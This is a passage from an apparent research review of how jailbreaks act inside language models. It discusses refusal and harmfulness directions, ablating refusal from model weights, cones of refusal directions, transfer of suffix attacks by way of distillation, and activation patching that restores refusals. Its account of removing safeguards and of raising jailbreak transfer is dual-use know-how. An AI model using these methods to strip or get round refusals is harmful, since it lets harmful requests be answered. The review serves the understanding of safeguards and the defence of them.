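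The main test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each asked plainly and inside one of five kinds of jailbreak wrapper. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the wrappers raised the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 27%. The harmfulness score still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803, down from 0.936 for the plain versions. But when Luo and colleagues compared the 27 wrapped requests that succeeded with the 73 that failed, the AUROC was 0.220, meaning the failed request had the higher score in about 78% of success-failure pairs.

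A likely reason is that the model is less likely to refuse a request it internally represents as less harmful. The wrappers can't fully explain the reversal, because the ranking was also reversed for plain requests (AUROC 0.128), although only five of those succeeded. The reversal held across three target models, seven families of attack and two judges.

Luo and colleagues used the score as a filter, with a threshold that blocked about 6% of harmless prompts. The filter stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. Harmful replies fell from 27 to 23, but they made up 35% of the replies to attacks that got through, compared with 27% without the filter.

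The internal features already contained the information needed to predict success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same features, with attack outcomes as the labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests. They kept all versions of a request in the same cross-validation fold, so the classifier could not do well just by remembering which requests were easy. What a probe predicts therefore depends heavily on its training labels.

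Prefilling shows even more clearly that detecting a harmful prompt is different from predicting whether an attack will succeed. Prefilling leaves the activations over the prompt unchanged, so a probe that reads them can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Kwon reports AUROCs of 0.990 to 1.000 for this task. The AUROC for predicting whether the prefilled model complied was between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

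### Attacks that transfer to other requests and models

An attack developed for one request or model often works on others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for internal measurements that predict when this happens. For each of four models, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried the resulting 10,000 suffixes on the other requests.

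They measured each plain request's projection on the refusal direction, and how much it changed with the suffix. They call the drop in projection the suffix push:

push = (h without suffix · r) − (h with suffix · r)

The push is how far a suffix lowers a request's projection onto the refusal direction, so a drop from 5 to 1 is a push of 4. Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to transfer, and requests that started with a lower projection were easier to jailbreak. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction also predicted transfer, but less strongly, and the strength varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in outcomes.

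These measurements fit the idea that suffixes work by pushing activations away from refusal, but a suffix that prevents refusal in some other way might also lower the projection as a side effect.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how jailbreaks transfer between models, first by measuring the models and then by changing them. They first tested 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model replied ten times to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 attack strategies with 313 harmful requests, and a StrongREJECT judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength on the source model is the mean score of that model's ten replies. The jailbreak succeeds on the target model if at least one of that model's ten replies scores 0.5 or higher.

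The similarity between two models' representations of text was measured on 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, the 100 others with the closest activations were identified separately in each model. Similarity is the number of links between neighbours that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in either. If an instruction's neighbours were A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in the other, the models would share two of four links, a similarity of 0.5. This method works even when the two models' activations have different numbers of components. Because the instructions are harmless, the measure should also depend little on how the models handle refusal.

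For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, again as an AUROC, and averaged the AUROCs for the two directions. Predictions tended to be better when the models were more similar. Some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROCs, but no highly similar pair had a low one. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

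In the second part, they tried to increase similarity by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student learned from the teacher's replies to harmless instructions and from its own refusals of harmful ones, but never from the teacher's replies to harmful requests. Similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, both for the existing collection of jailbreaks and for new suffixes optimised on the student.

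For the existing collection of jailbreaks, distillation made success on the student a better predictor of success on the teacher. Distillation changed only the student, so each jailbreak was exactly as effective against the teacher as before, but different jailbreaks now counted as strong on the student. In an invented example, attacks 3, 4 and 5 work on the teacher. Before distillation, attacks 1 to 4 work on the student, and half of them transfer to the teacher. Afterwards, attacks 3 to 6 work on the student, and three quarters of them transfer.

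Angell and colleagues conclude that the added similarity caused the improvement in transfer. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they manipulated the student's training and measured the similarity that resulted. Imitating the teacher might also change other traits of the student, such as its style of reply and how readily it follows odd instructions, and any of these could affect which jailbreaks work on it. They also observe that transfer did not closely follow similarity during training, which they attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. They found that distilling between models of the same family has almost no effect on similarity, so a good test would be to check whether transfer also stays the same in those pairs.

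### Readable directions that do not steer

In two 2026 studies that did not involve jailbreaks, adding a probe's direction to a model's activations mostly failed to change the behaviour associated with the property the probe could read.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, started from a finding in behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled. They wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled, and computed the average difference in activations at layer 18 of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. On new pairs, the settled version had the higher projection onto this difference 91.1% of the time. The figure was 80.6% for pairs that went on to ask the model for a bet or investment decision.

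The projection's apparent link to the model's choices came from differences between the prompts. Without controls, a rise of one standard deviation in the projection went with a bet about 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject of the prompt, the size of the amount and similar features, the difference shrank to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Across pairs, the correlation between the gap in projection and the gap in behaviour was 0.072 for bets and 0.001 for a separate rating of risk preference. Any study that compares projections across different kinds of prompts risks the same problem.

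Steering also had little effect. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the final token with five strengths, four positive and one negative, on 648 prompts. The median change in both measures was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs with positive steering, but it also rose by 12 francs with negative steering, which should have lowered it.

They argue that this lack of symmetry rules out the objection that the steering was too weak, because negative steering should still have produced some movement in the other direction. This is not a very good argument, since an edit too weak to have an effect in one direction would probably be too weak in the other as well. Another of their tests provides a better reply. The model had to say whether the outcome was settled, and steering changed the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8% in one direction and to 12.0% in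 the other, so it had some influence on the model. But the effect was small, and the test used a slightly different steering direction and accidentally repeated the instructions in some prompts. They claim the null result only for this model, layer and method of steering.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran a larger experiment on six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at eight points in training. Pythia models are not trained to refuse, and the tasks were simple contrasts between answer formats. Probes could read the relevant property almost perfectly in every case, with AUROCs of at least 0.990, even very early in training. Xun then added each probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations and measured the change e in the logit of the right answer relative to its strongest competitor. A matched-norm control repeated this with random directions,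 and the result is a standardised score:

z = (e − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of those effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. Of the other five, it was significantly harmful in four, all within the first 2,000 training steps, and helpful in one. Chance would produce about two scores outside this range in 48 tests. Xun makes no claim about the positive result but thinks the four negative ones are too similar in sign and timing to be noise.

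In response to the objection that the intervention was too weak, Xun argues that adding the probe's own direction most directly tests whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering, and that using the same simple edit everywhere allows a fair comparison between models. The effect also stayed flat at every strength tested. The matched-norm control is less helpful here than Xun suggests, because an edit too small to matter would show no effect with either the probe's direction or a random one. In the two largest models, the typical effect of a random direction was 0.029 and 0.033, while no probe direction had an average effect above 0.016 in any model. A modest real effect in those two models would therefore have been hard to detect. The flat response to increasing strength is better evidence, though only within the range of strengths tested.

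A direction can also affect the model without giving useful control over it. *Decodable but Not Corrected* studies errors on medical questions. Its 2026 experiments with fixed linear steering found no relationship between a probe's confidence in a case and how much steering changed that case (r = −0.002). Erasing the property from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, apparently because the model uses much of the same information to answer correctly.

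A property may influence a model's behavior even if steering along one direction fails, because another direction might work. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model follows, such as to reply in JSON or in plain text. Steering along the direction that best separated the activations worked poorly and led to refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, did control which instruction the model followed. So even if steering along the axis that Park and colleagues found had no effect, the system prompt might still change attack success through activations in another direction.

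## Experiments that remove or add one direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in each of 13 chat models that separates harmful from harmless requests. Directions that separate two kinds of prompt often fail to steer the model, but these also control whether it refuses. Later experiments found other directions that control refusal, and evidence that a model can stop refusing for several different reasons.

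### Finding the refusal direction

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at each layer and post-instruction token. Each difference was a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and 5 such tokens would have 160 candidates. They tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts and kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal the most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it barely changed output on harmless prompts.

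They therefore chose the direction for the same effects that they measured in the main experiment. The experiment isn't circular, because it used new prompts, but this choice limits what the name "refusal direction" means. The direction controls refusal, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something like harm or danger.

In the main experiment, removing the direction reduced refusals on a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it induced refusals on a set of 100 harmless ones, but addition may be much less effective in some models. While choosing the directions, the researchers measured the log-odds that a reply would open with a refusal token, log(p / (1 − p)), where 0 means an even chance. Adding the direction to harmless prompts gave average log-odds of 7.7 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but only 0.1 in the 70-billion-parameter one, which corresponds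 to a probability of about 53%. On this measure, the evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal is much stronger for the smaller model.

General damage to the models is unlikely to explain why they stopped refusing, because removing the direction lowered most knowledge and reasoning scores by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

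### System prompts and suffixes

To compare the removal with ordinary jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues built it into the weights of the models, which is mathematically equivalent to editing the activations. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and its classifier as the judge. These are some of the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Unaltered, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
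|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt had a large effect on the Llama 2 models and little on the Qwen models. Llama 2 models may respond more to system prompts in general, as the wording of the default prompts seems to explain little of the difference. The default Llama 2 prompt warns at length against harmful content, while the Qwen prompt only tells the model to be a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 prompt to two of the altered Qwen models, the success rates fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% and from 84.3% to 78.0%. They also tried 12 system prompts on the 7-billion-parameter models, and the success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of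 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

The Llama 2 results are also evidence against the idea that one direction controls refusal. After the direction is removed, the activations have zero projection on it with or without a system prompt. The system prompt still lowered the attack's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model by 57 points, so it must have affected the replies through other parts of the activations. Arditi and colleagues list chat templates without a system prompt, so they may have missed a direction that matters only when a system prompt is present.

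They also looked at how an optimised suffix affects the direction, using one suffix on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, first alone, then with the suffix, and then with random suffixes of the same length. For each run they calculated the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last input token:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

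Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was high for the plain requests and stayed high with a random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix. With the optimised suffix, the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction also contributed much less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

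In this experiment, Arditi and colleagues measured the projection onto the refusal direction but did not restore it while the suffix was in place, so its fall may have accompanied the jailbreak without causing it. Ben-Tov and colleagues later blocked attention from the suffix in a different model, which provided causal evidence for the role of attention.

All 13 models have open weights, as do the models in the later experiments that revised this account. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to proprietary or larger models.

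### Several directions that control refusal

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, however varied the refusals are. The notation in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) makes this easy to see. Let hᵢ be the activation for harmful prompt i and m the average activation for harmless prompts. Each harmful prompt then has its own difference,

ρᵢ = hᵢ − m

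and the refusal direction is the average of these differences. If two prompts had differences of (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average would be (2, 2), although neither prompt's difference points that way. The paper reports that training a model on more varied refusal openings can spread the differences over more directions and make removing the average less effective. The success of removing one direction may therefore partly reflect how uniformly developers have trained their models to refuse.

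Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averaging to find directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They optimised each direction so that adding more of it would make refusal more likely, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. On average, removing a direction found this way lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than removing the difference between averages. This suggests that the difference between averages includes something besides refusal.

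They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. An N-dimensional cone contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where b₁ to b_N are at right angles to each other, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains every direction between the two, such as (0.6, 0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone tended to get weaker as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models.

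A cone doesn't by itself show that there is more than one mechanism, because removing one direction might also suppress another, even if the two are at right angles. Let r and v be two such directions, each of length 1. Removing v doesn't immediately change the projection on r, since

r · (h − (v · h)v) = r · h − (v · h)(r · v) = r · h

But the next layer receives a different activation and may write less along r than it otherwise would. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect with the difference-in-means direction and a refusal direction orthogonal to it. Removing either one reduced the cosine similarity between later activations and the other direction.

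Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. If all refusal directions acted through the one that Arditi and colleagues found, no other direction could be independent of it and still affect refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues added this requirement to their search and found several directions that approximately met it. Removing any one of them made attacks succeed significantly more often than removing a random direction, although the effect shrank with each further direction they found.

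They also removed several of these directions together in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more gave a higher rate than removing the difference between averages. Removing several differences between averages, taken from different layers, did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that the independent directions are not just repeated estimates of the same thing.

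When removing one direction stops a refusal, the other independent directions are still present, so they can't produce that refusal on their own. Refusal of such a request therefore works more like a circuit that needs several signals at once than one that needs only a single signal.

The claim that the directions correspond to separate mechanisms is harder to establish. The test compares activations only at the last token and only along the two directions, so both directions could still feed into the same component in a later layer. The search also used, as its targets, harmful answers that the model had produced with the original direction removed, so it optimised every new direction to reproduce an effect of removing the original one. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target answers throughout may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

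They did show that a prompt can suppress one of the new directions, by optimising suffixes both to jailbreak the model and to suppress the first independent direction. These suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. It is unclear whether ordinary suffixes, which aren't optimised to suppress the direction, also suppress it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examines 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests for things the model cannot do and questions that lack necessary information. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of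 direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

Removing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in four categories unrelated to safety. Adding a direction had hidden such differences. Strong steering may do this because experimenters choose its strength to produce refusals rather than to match the shifts that prompts cause.

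### Harmfulness and refusal

Since models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, the refusal direction could reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

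At the last token of the request, activations for answered harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for answered harmless ones. At the last template token, just before the reply, they were closer to those for answered harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore seem to depend more on harmfulness at the end of the request and more on refusal just before the reply. The template tokens after the request also seem to help produce refusals, since leaving them out lowered the refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by about 15 and 17 percentage points in the other two models.

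Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from average activations at the end of the request, and a refusal direction from average activations just before the reply. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse. At the best layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100% of the time. To distinguish their effects, the researchers needed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects.

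In this task, which they call reply inversion, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A rise in judged harmfulness should now produce an agreeable word instead of a refusal. The main results were:

| Request | Usual answer | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
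|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Adding it moves answers to "Certainly" | Adding it generally leaves "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtracting it moves answers to "No" | Subtracting it leaves "Certainly" |

Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request did not move the answer to "Certainly", as it should have if the direction represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal and does not always change the model's judgement of harm.

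The evidence is better for the harmfulness direction than for that conclusion about the refusal direction. "No" is a refusal-like word, and subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce affirmative answers, so the direction may push the model towards particular words. A push towards "No" or "Certainly" could hide a rise or a fall, respectively, in judged harm. Using neutral answers, such as A and B, would reduce this problem.

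The distinction matters for jailbreaks because an attack might make a request look harmless to the model, or might prevent a refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness score at the end of the request:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ harmful) − cos(h, μ harmless)]

μ harmful and μ harmless are the average activations for the two kinds of request, so a positive score means that the activations are closer on average to the harmful ones. Among successful attacks, the score was positive for 91% to 100% of those with optimised suffixes, depending on the model, and for 42% to 75% of those that rewrote the request to be more persuasive. Attacks using jailbreak templates had positive scores 100% of the time in both Llama models but 54% of the time in Qwen 2. These results suggest that persuasion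 works by making the request appear less harmful more often than suffixes do, and that suffixes mostly suppress refusal in some other way.

Luo and colleagues found that successful attacks tended to have lower harmfulness scores than failed ones. This does not necessarily conflict with the above, because a lower score can still be positive. They also measured at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues think refusal has more influence than harmfulness, so the harmfulness score may have partly measured refusal.

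Kwon tested whether adding a harm direction to a model's activations over the reply can restore refusals during a prefill attack. Without the addition, the model refused at most 7% of harmful requests under this attack. As a control, he added vectors of the same norm at right angles to the harm direction. The harm direction restored significantly more refusals than the control, so it can still influence the reply after a prefilled opening. However, the control accounted for between a third and a half of the increase, which means a large part of the apparent repair came from disturbing the model. The effect was fairly specific to harmful requests, since the edited model refused 12% and 0% of harmless ones at the two layers he tested.

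### The same harmful behaviour after different changes

Two models that answer the same share of harmful requests may have lost their refusals for different reasons. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, studied this by altering a Qwen 2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model in three ways. They removed the refusal direction from the weights, trained the model to imitate harmful answers (supervised fine-tuning), or had it generate its own answers and rewarded the harmful ones (reinforcement learning).

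All three changes produced models that scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness on two collections of requests, according to GPT-4o-mini. To see whether the refusal direction still worked in these models, Kabir and Tiganj tried to restore it. Let v be the original model's refusal direction, a₀ the projection of its activation on v, and a the altered model's projection for the same prompt. The repair is

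h′ = h + λ(a₀ − a)v

With λ = 1, the projection onto v returns to its original value and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The reported results are the best across the different layers and values of λ tested, with random directions as a control. In both model families, the repair restored refusals strongly after direction removal, partly after reinforcement learning, and hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning.

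These results need different interpretations because the altered models did not all have the same projection before the repair. Suppose the projection is 5 in the original model, 0 after direction removal, 4 after reinforcement learning and 2 after fine-tuning. These invented numbers follow the order that Kabir and Tiganj found. With λ = 1, the repair adds 5, 1 and 3 respectively. The strong repair after direction removal is unsurprising, since it puts back what the experimenters removed. After reinforcement learning, most of the original projection remained but no longer led to refusal, so a change elsewhere must have contributed to the harmful replies.

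The failure after supervised fine-tuning is harder to explain. Later layers may have stopped responding to the old direction, or the model may now represent refusal along a different one. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the model more generally, since the Llama model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and a model that has lost this much ability may also be unable to refuse properly. Kabir and Tiganj caution that they did not fully match the training settings, that they did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and that the repair test alone cannot show whether a model's safety representations have survived.

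They also tested the models' behaviour by telling them to think about safety before answering. The table compares the resulting change in harmfulness scores with the repair results. It also gives compliance rates from a separate set of requests:

| Model | Change | Compliance rate | Harmfulness score, before and after safety instruction | Effect of restoring the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Direction removal | 68.7% | Moderate fall | Strong |
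| Qwen 2.5 | Reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 5.0 to 1.0 | Partial |
| Qwen 2.5 | Supervised fine-tuning | 67.3% | 4.8 to 4.1 | Almost none |
| Llama 3.1 | Direction removal | 77.6% | Larger fall than in Qwen | Strong |
| Llama 3.1 | Reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 5.0 to 2.7 | Partial |
| Llama 3.1 | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 4.9 to 2.5 | Almost none |

The Llama models complied with this second set of requests at different rates, so whether all three changes produce similar behaviour depends on the measure. The Qwen models allow a fairer comparison because their compliance rates were all between 67.3% and 74.4%.

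Kabir and Tiganj say that the safety instruction had a negligible effect after supervised fine-tuning but a large one after reinforcement learning. This reasonably describes the Qwen results but not the Llama results, where the instruction lowered the score by 2.4 points after fine-tuning and 2.3 after reinforcement learning. The repair test distinguishes the two kinds of training in both model families, but the safety instruction clearly does so only in Qwen.

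In another test, the altered models rated how harmful each request was and how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it. They answered with letters standing for points on a scale, which avoids the problem with "Certainly" and "No" in the reply inversion task. After reinforcement learning, both models rated harmful requests much as the originals did. After direction removal, the Llama model's ratings also stayed close to the original, which supports Zhao and colleagues' view that refusal can change without the judgement of harm changing. The Qwen model's ratings got noticeably worse, so refusal and the judgement of harm may be less separate in that model.

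Supervised fine-tuning badly damaged these ratings in both families, but Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples made models comply while barely changing their harmfulness scores. The difference may come from the training data. Zhao and colleagues used answers that the same model had given under steering, and learning these probably required less change than imitating answers from elsewhere. They also measured activations directly, while Kabir and Tiganj asked the models questions, and a damaged model could still represent harmfulness but be unable to report it.

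Despite these uncertainties, the repair results are strong evidence that equal attack success rates can have different causes. The Qwen models complied at similar rates, but the same intervention restored refusals in one and had almost no effect in another. These models had altered weights, which jailbreak prompts don't change, so the three causes need not correspond to three kinds of jailbreak. But the difference between suffixes and persuasion suggests that jailbreak prompts can also succeed for different reasons. Kumar and Ahuja look for a separate explanation of each successful jailbreak by finding the smallest set of changes to the model's activations that restores the refusal.

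## Experiments that copy activations between runs

A model may refuse a plainly worded harmful request but answer the same request inside a jailbreak. Experimenters can copy activations from one run into the other to test which differences between the two runs affect the reply.

### The matched-pair design

The experimenter first checks that the model refuses the plain version of a request and gives harmful help with the jailbreak version. The experimenter then repeats the jailbreak run with activations patched in from the plain run and scores the model's full reply. Repeating this for many requests gives a flip rate, the share of successful jailbreaks that turn into refusals. This is different from the fall in the attack success rate.

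Copying an activation from a jailbreak run into a refused run tests whether the refusal survives, which is easy to confuse with testing whether the reverse copy restores a refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes the first kind of copying for an attention head, but interprets a large effect as a sign that the head restores the refusal. The experiment can only show that the head's jailbreak activation weakens a refusal.

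A jailbreak rarely matches the plain request token by token, so some researchers copy activations only at the template tokens or lengthen the plain request to match. Others write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, or copy activations averaged over many runs. The choice of method affects what the results mean.

### Copying from successful attacks into failed ones

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned most of 300 failed suffix attacks into successes by copying in attention outputs from a successful attack on the same request. They copied the outputs at the template tokens in every layer. The failed suffix was either random or another one generated by GCG. Each pair had a successful reply that a StrongREJECT classifier scored at 0.65 or more and a failed reply that it scored at 0.35 or less, which excluded borderline cases.

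Also copying activations at the first tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly, and most of this gain came within a few tokens. The paper concludes that the attack works through a shallow mechanism, concentrated just before the reply.

This patch reproduces the successful run's whole residual stream at the template tokens by copying every attention output there. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so their residual streams start from the same vectors. Each layer then adds an attention output, which the patch copies, and a feed-forward output, which depends only on the vector at that position. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of the reply from the residual stream at the last template token, so these must also match the successful run. The experiment therefore tests whether the model goes on to give harmful help after the first token, when it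 can still attend to the failed prompt.

The template tokens seem to affect the rest of the reply as well as its first words, so an agreeable opening is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In their other experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens. This stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, even when they prefilled the reply with an agreeable opening such as "Sure".

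It is less clear which part of the copied activations matters. An attention output is a sum of contributions from all the earlier tokens, so Ben-Tov and colleagues could measure how much of it comes from the suffix. If a is the total attention output at the last template token and c is the suffix's contribution,

suffix share = (c · a) / (a · a)

If the attention output is a = (4, 0) and the suffix contributes c = (3, 1), the suffix's share is (c · a)/(a · a) = 12/16, or 0.75. In successful attacks, the suffix supplied almost all of the attention output in some layers, and the harmful request supplied very little. Copying the whole output therefore both adds the suffix's contribution and removes most of the request's. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute the restored jailbreaks to information from the suffix, but losing information from the request may matter just as much. Copying only the suffix's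 part of the sum would help separate these explanations.

### Finding a few changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja copy much less at a time. Their method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of changes that makes a particular jailbreak fail. They started with 10,800 prompts from 35 jailbreak methods and kept the test pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. This left 222 to 438 pairs for each of four models.

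Each change affects one feature at one token. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Let v be a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, h_J the activation in the jailbreak run and h_P the matching activation in the plain run. The patch is

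h′ = h_J + ((h_P − h_J) · v) v

This patch is the same edit as Kabir and Tiganj's repair with λ = 1, except that the target projection comes from the plain run. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), h_J = (2, 1) and h_P = (5, 2.5). The projections of h_J and h_P onto v are 2 and 5, so the patch adds 3v to h_J and gives (3.8, 3.4). Steering along v with a strength of 3 would give the same result, but in patching the plain run determines the strength.

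To choose the patches, LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply in the two runs. With p for the plain run and q for the jailbreak run, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Trying every patch would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each one:

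predicted change in KL = (slope of KL along v) × ((h_P − h_J) · v)

If KL falls by 0.5 for each unit of movement along v, and the patch moves the activation 3 units, the predicted change in KL is −1.5. LOCA applies the patch with the largest predicted fall. It then recalculates all the estimates, because patches can interact, and repeats the process. On Llama, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.809, with the largest errors in the earliest layer tested.

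| Model | Average patches needed | Where this worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | Layer 36 onwards |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | Layer 10 |

Two earlier methods usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. LOCA is therefore unlikely to work just by disturbing the model, since 20 patches of the same kind would also disturb it. However, the comparison gives LOCA an advantage, because the earlier methods were designed to find features that matter to refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to individual jailbreaks. Those methods average the slope over all tokens and choose every patch at the start. When Kumar and Ahuja changed LOCA to do the same on Gemma 2, it also performed worse.

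The numbers in the table also depend on a generous definition of refusal. LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches the first token of the plain reply. Kumar and Ahuja checked full replies for 50 Llama pairs and found that fewer jailbreaks succeeded with LOCA's patches than with the other methods'. But they checked the replies after all 20 patches, so the result doesn't show that six are enough to prevent harmful help. They also describe jailbreaks in which the model begins by refusing and then answers anyway, and a measure based on the first token can't detect when a patch fixes these.

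Kumar and Ahuja stretch the plain request to fit the jailbreak, but matching the request tokens at random worked about as well. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety-related information. If so, a patch moves the activation towards a value typical of the refused request, rather than undoing what the jailbreak did to a particular word. An average over other refused requests might then work equally well, and the explanations would be less specific to one jailbreak than they appear.

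In Kumar and Ahuja's case study, a jailbreak that put Llama in a pretend developer mode got it to answer a request about acquiring firearms illegally. At layer 11, two patches were enough to restore the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to requests for computer code. This suggests that the jailbreak made the request look less harmful and more like ordinary programming. At layer 3, it took five patches, and their features were much harder to interpret. One feature responded to full stops in texts about chemical companies, and the last patch strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. The patches clearly affected the first token at both layers, but the explanation of the jailbreak depends on how Kumar and Ahuja interpreted the features, and they admit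 they may have misread them.

Because they selected only successful jailbreaks, the sample also contains more of the attack types that work best on each model.

### Where copied activations change the reply

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of lining up the two prompts by pairing prompts that differ in one important word, for example a request to make a bomb with a request to make a cake. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, at one position and three adjacent layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused. They did this for 40 pairs, aligned at the word that differed.

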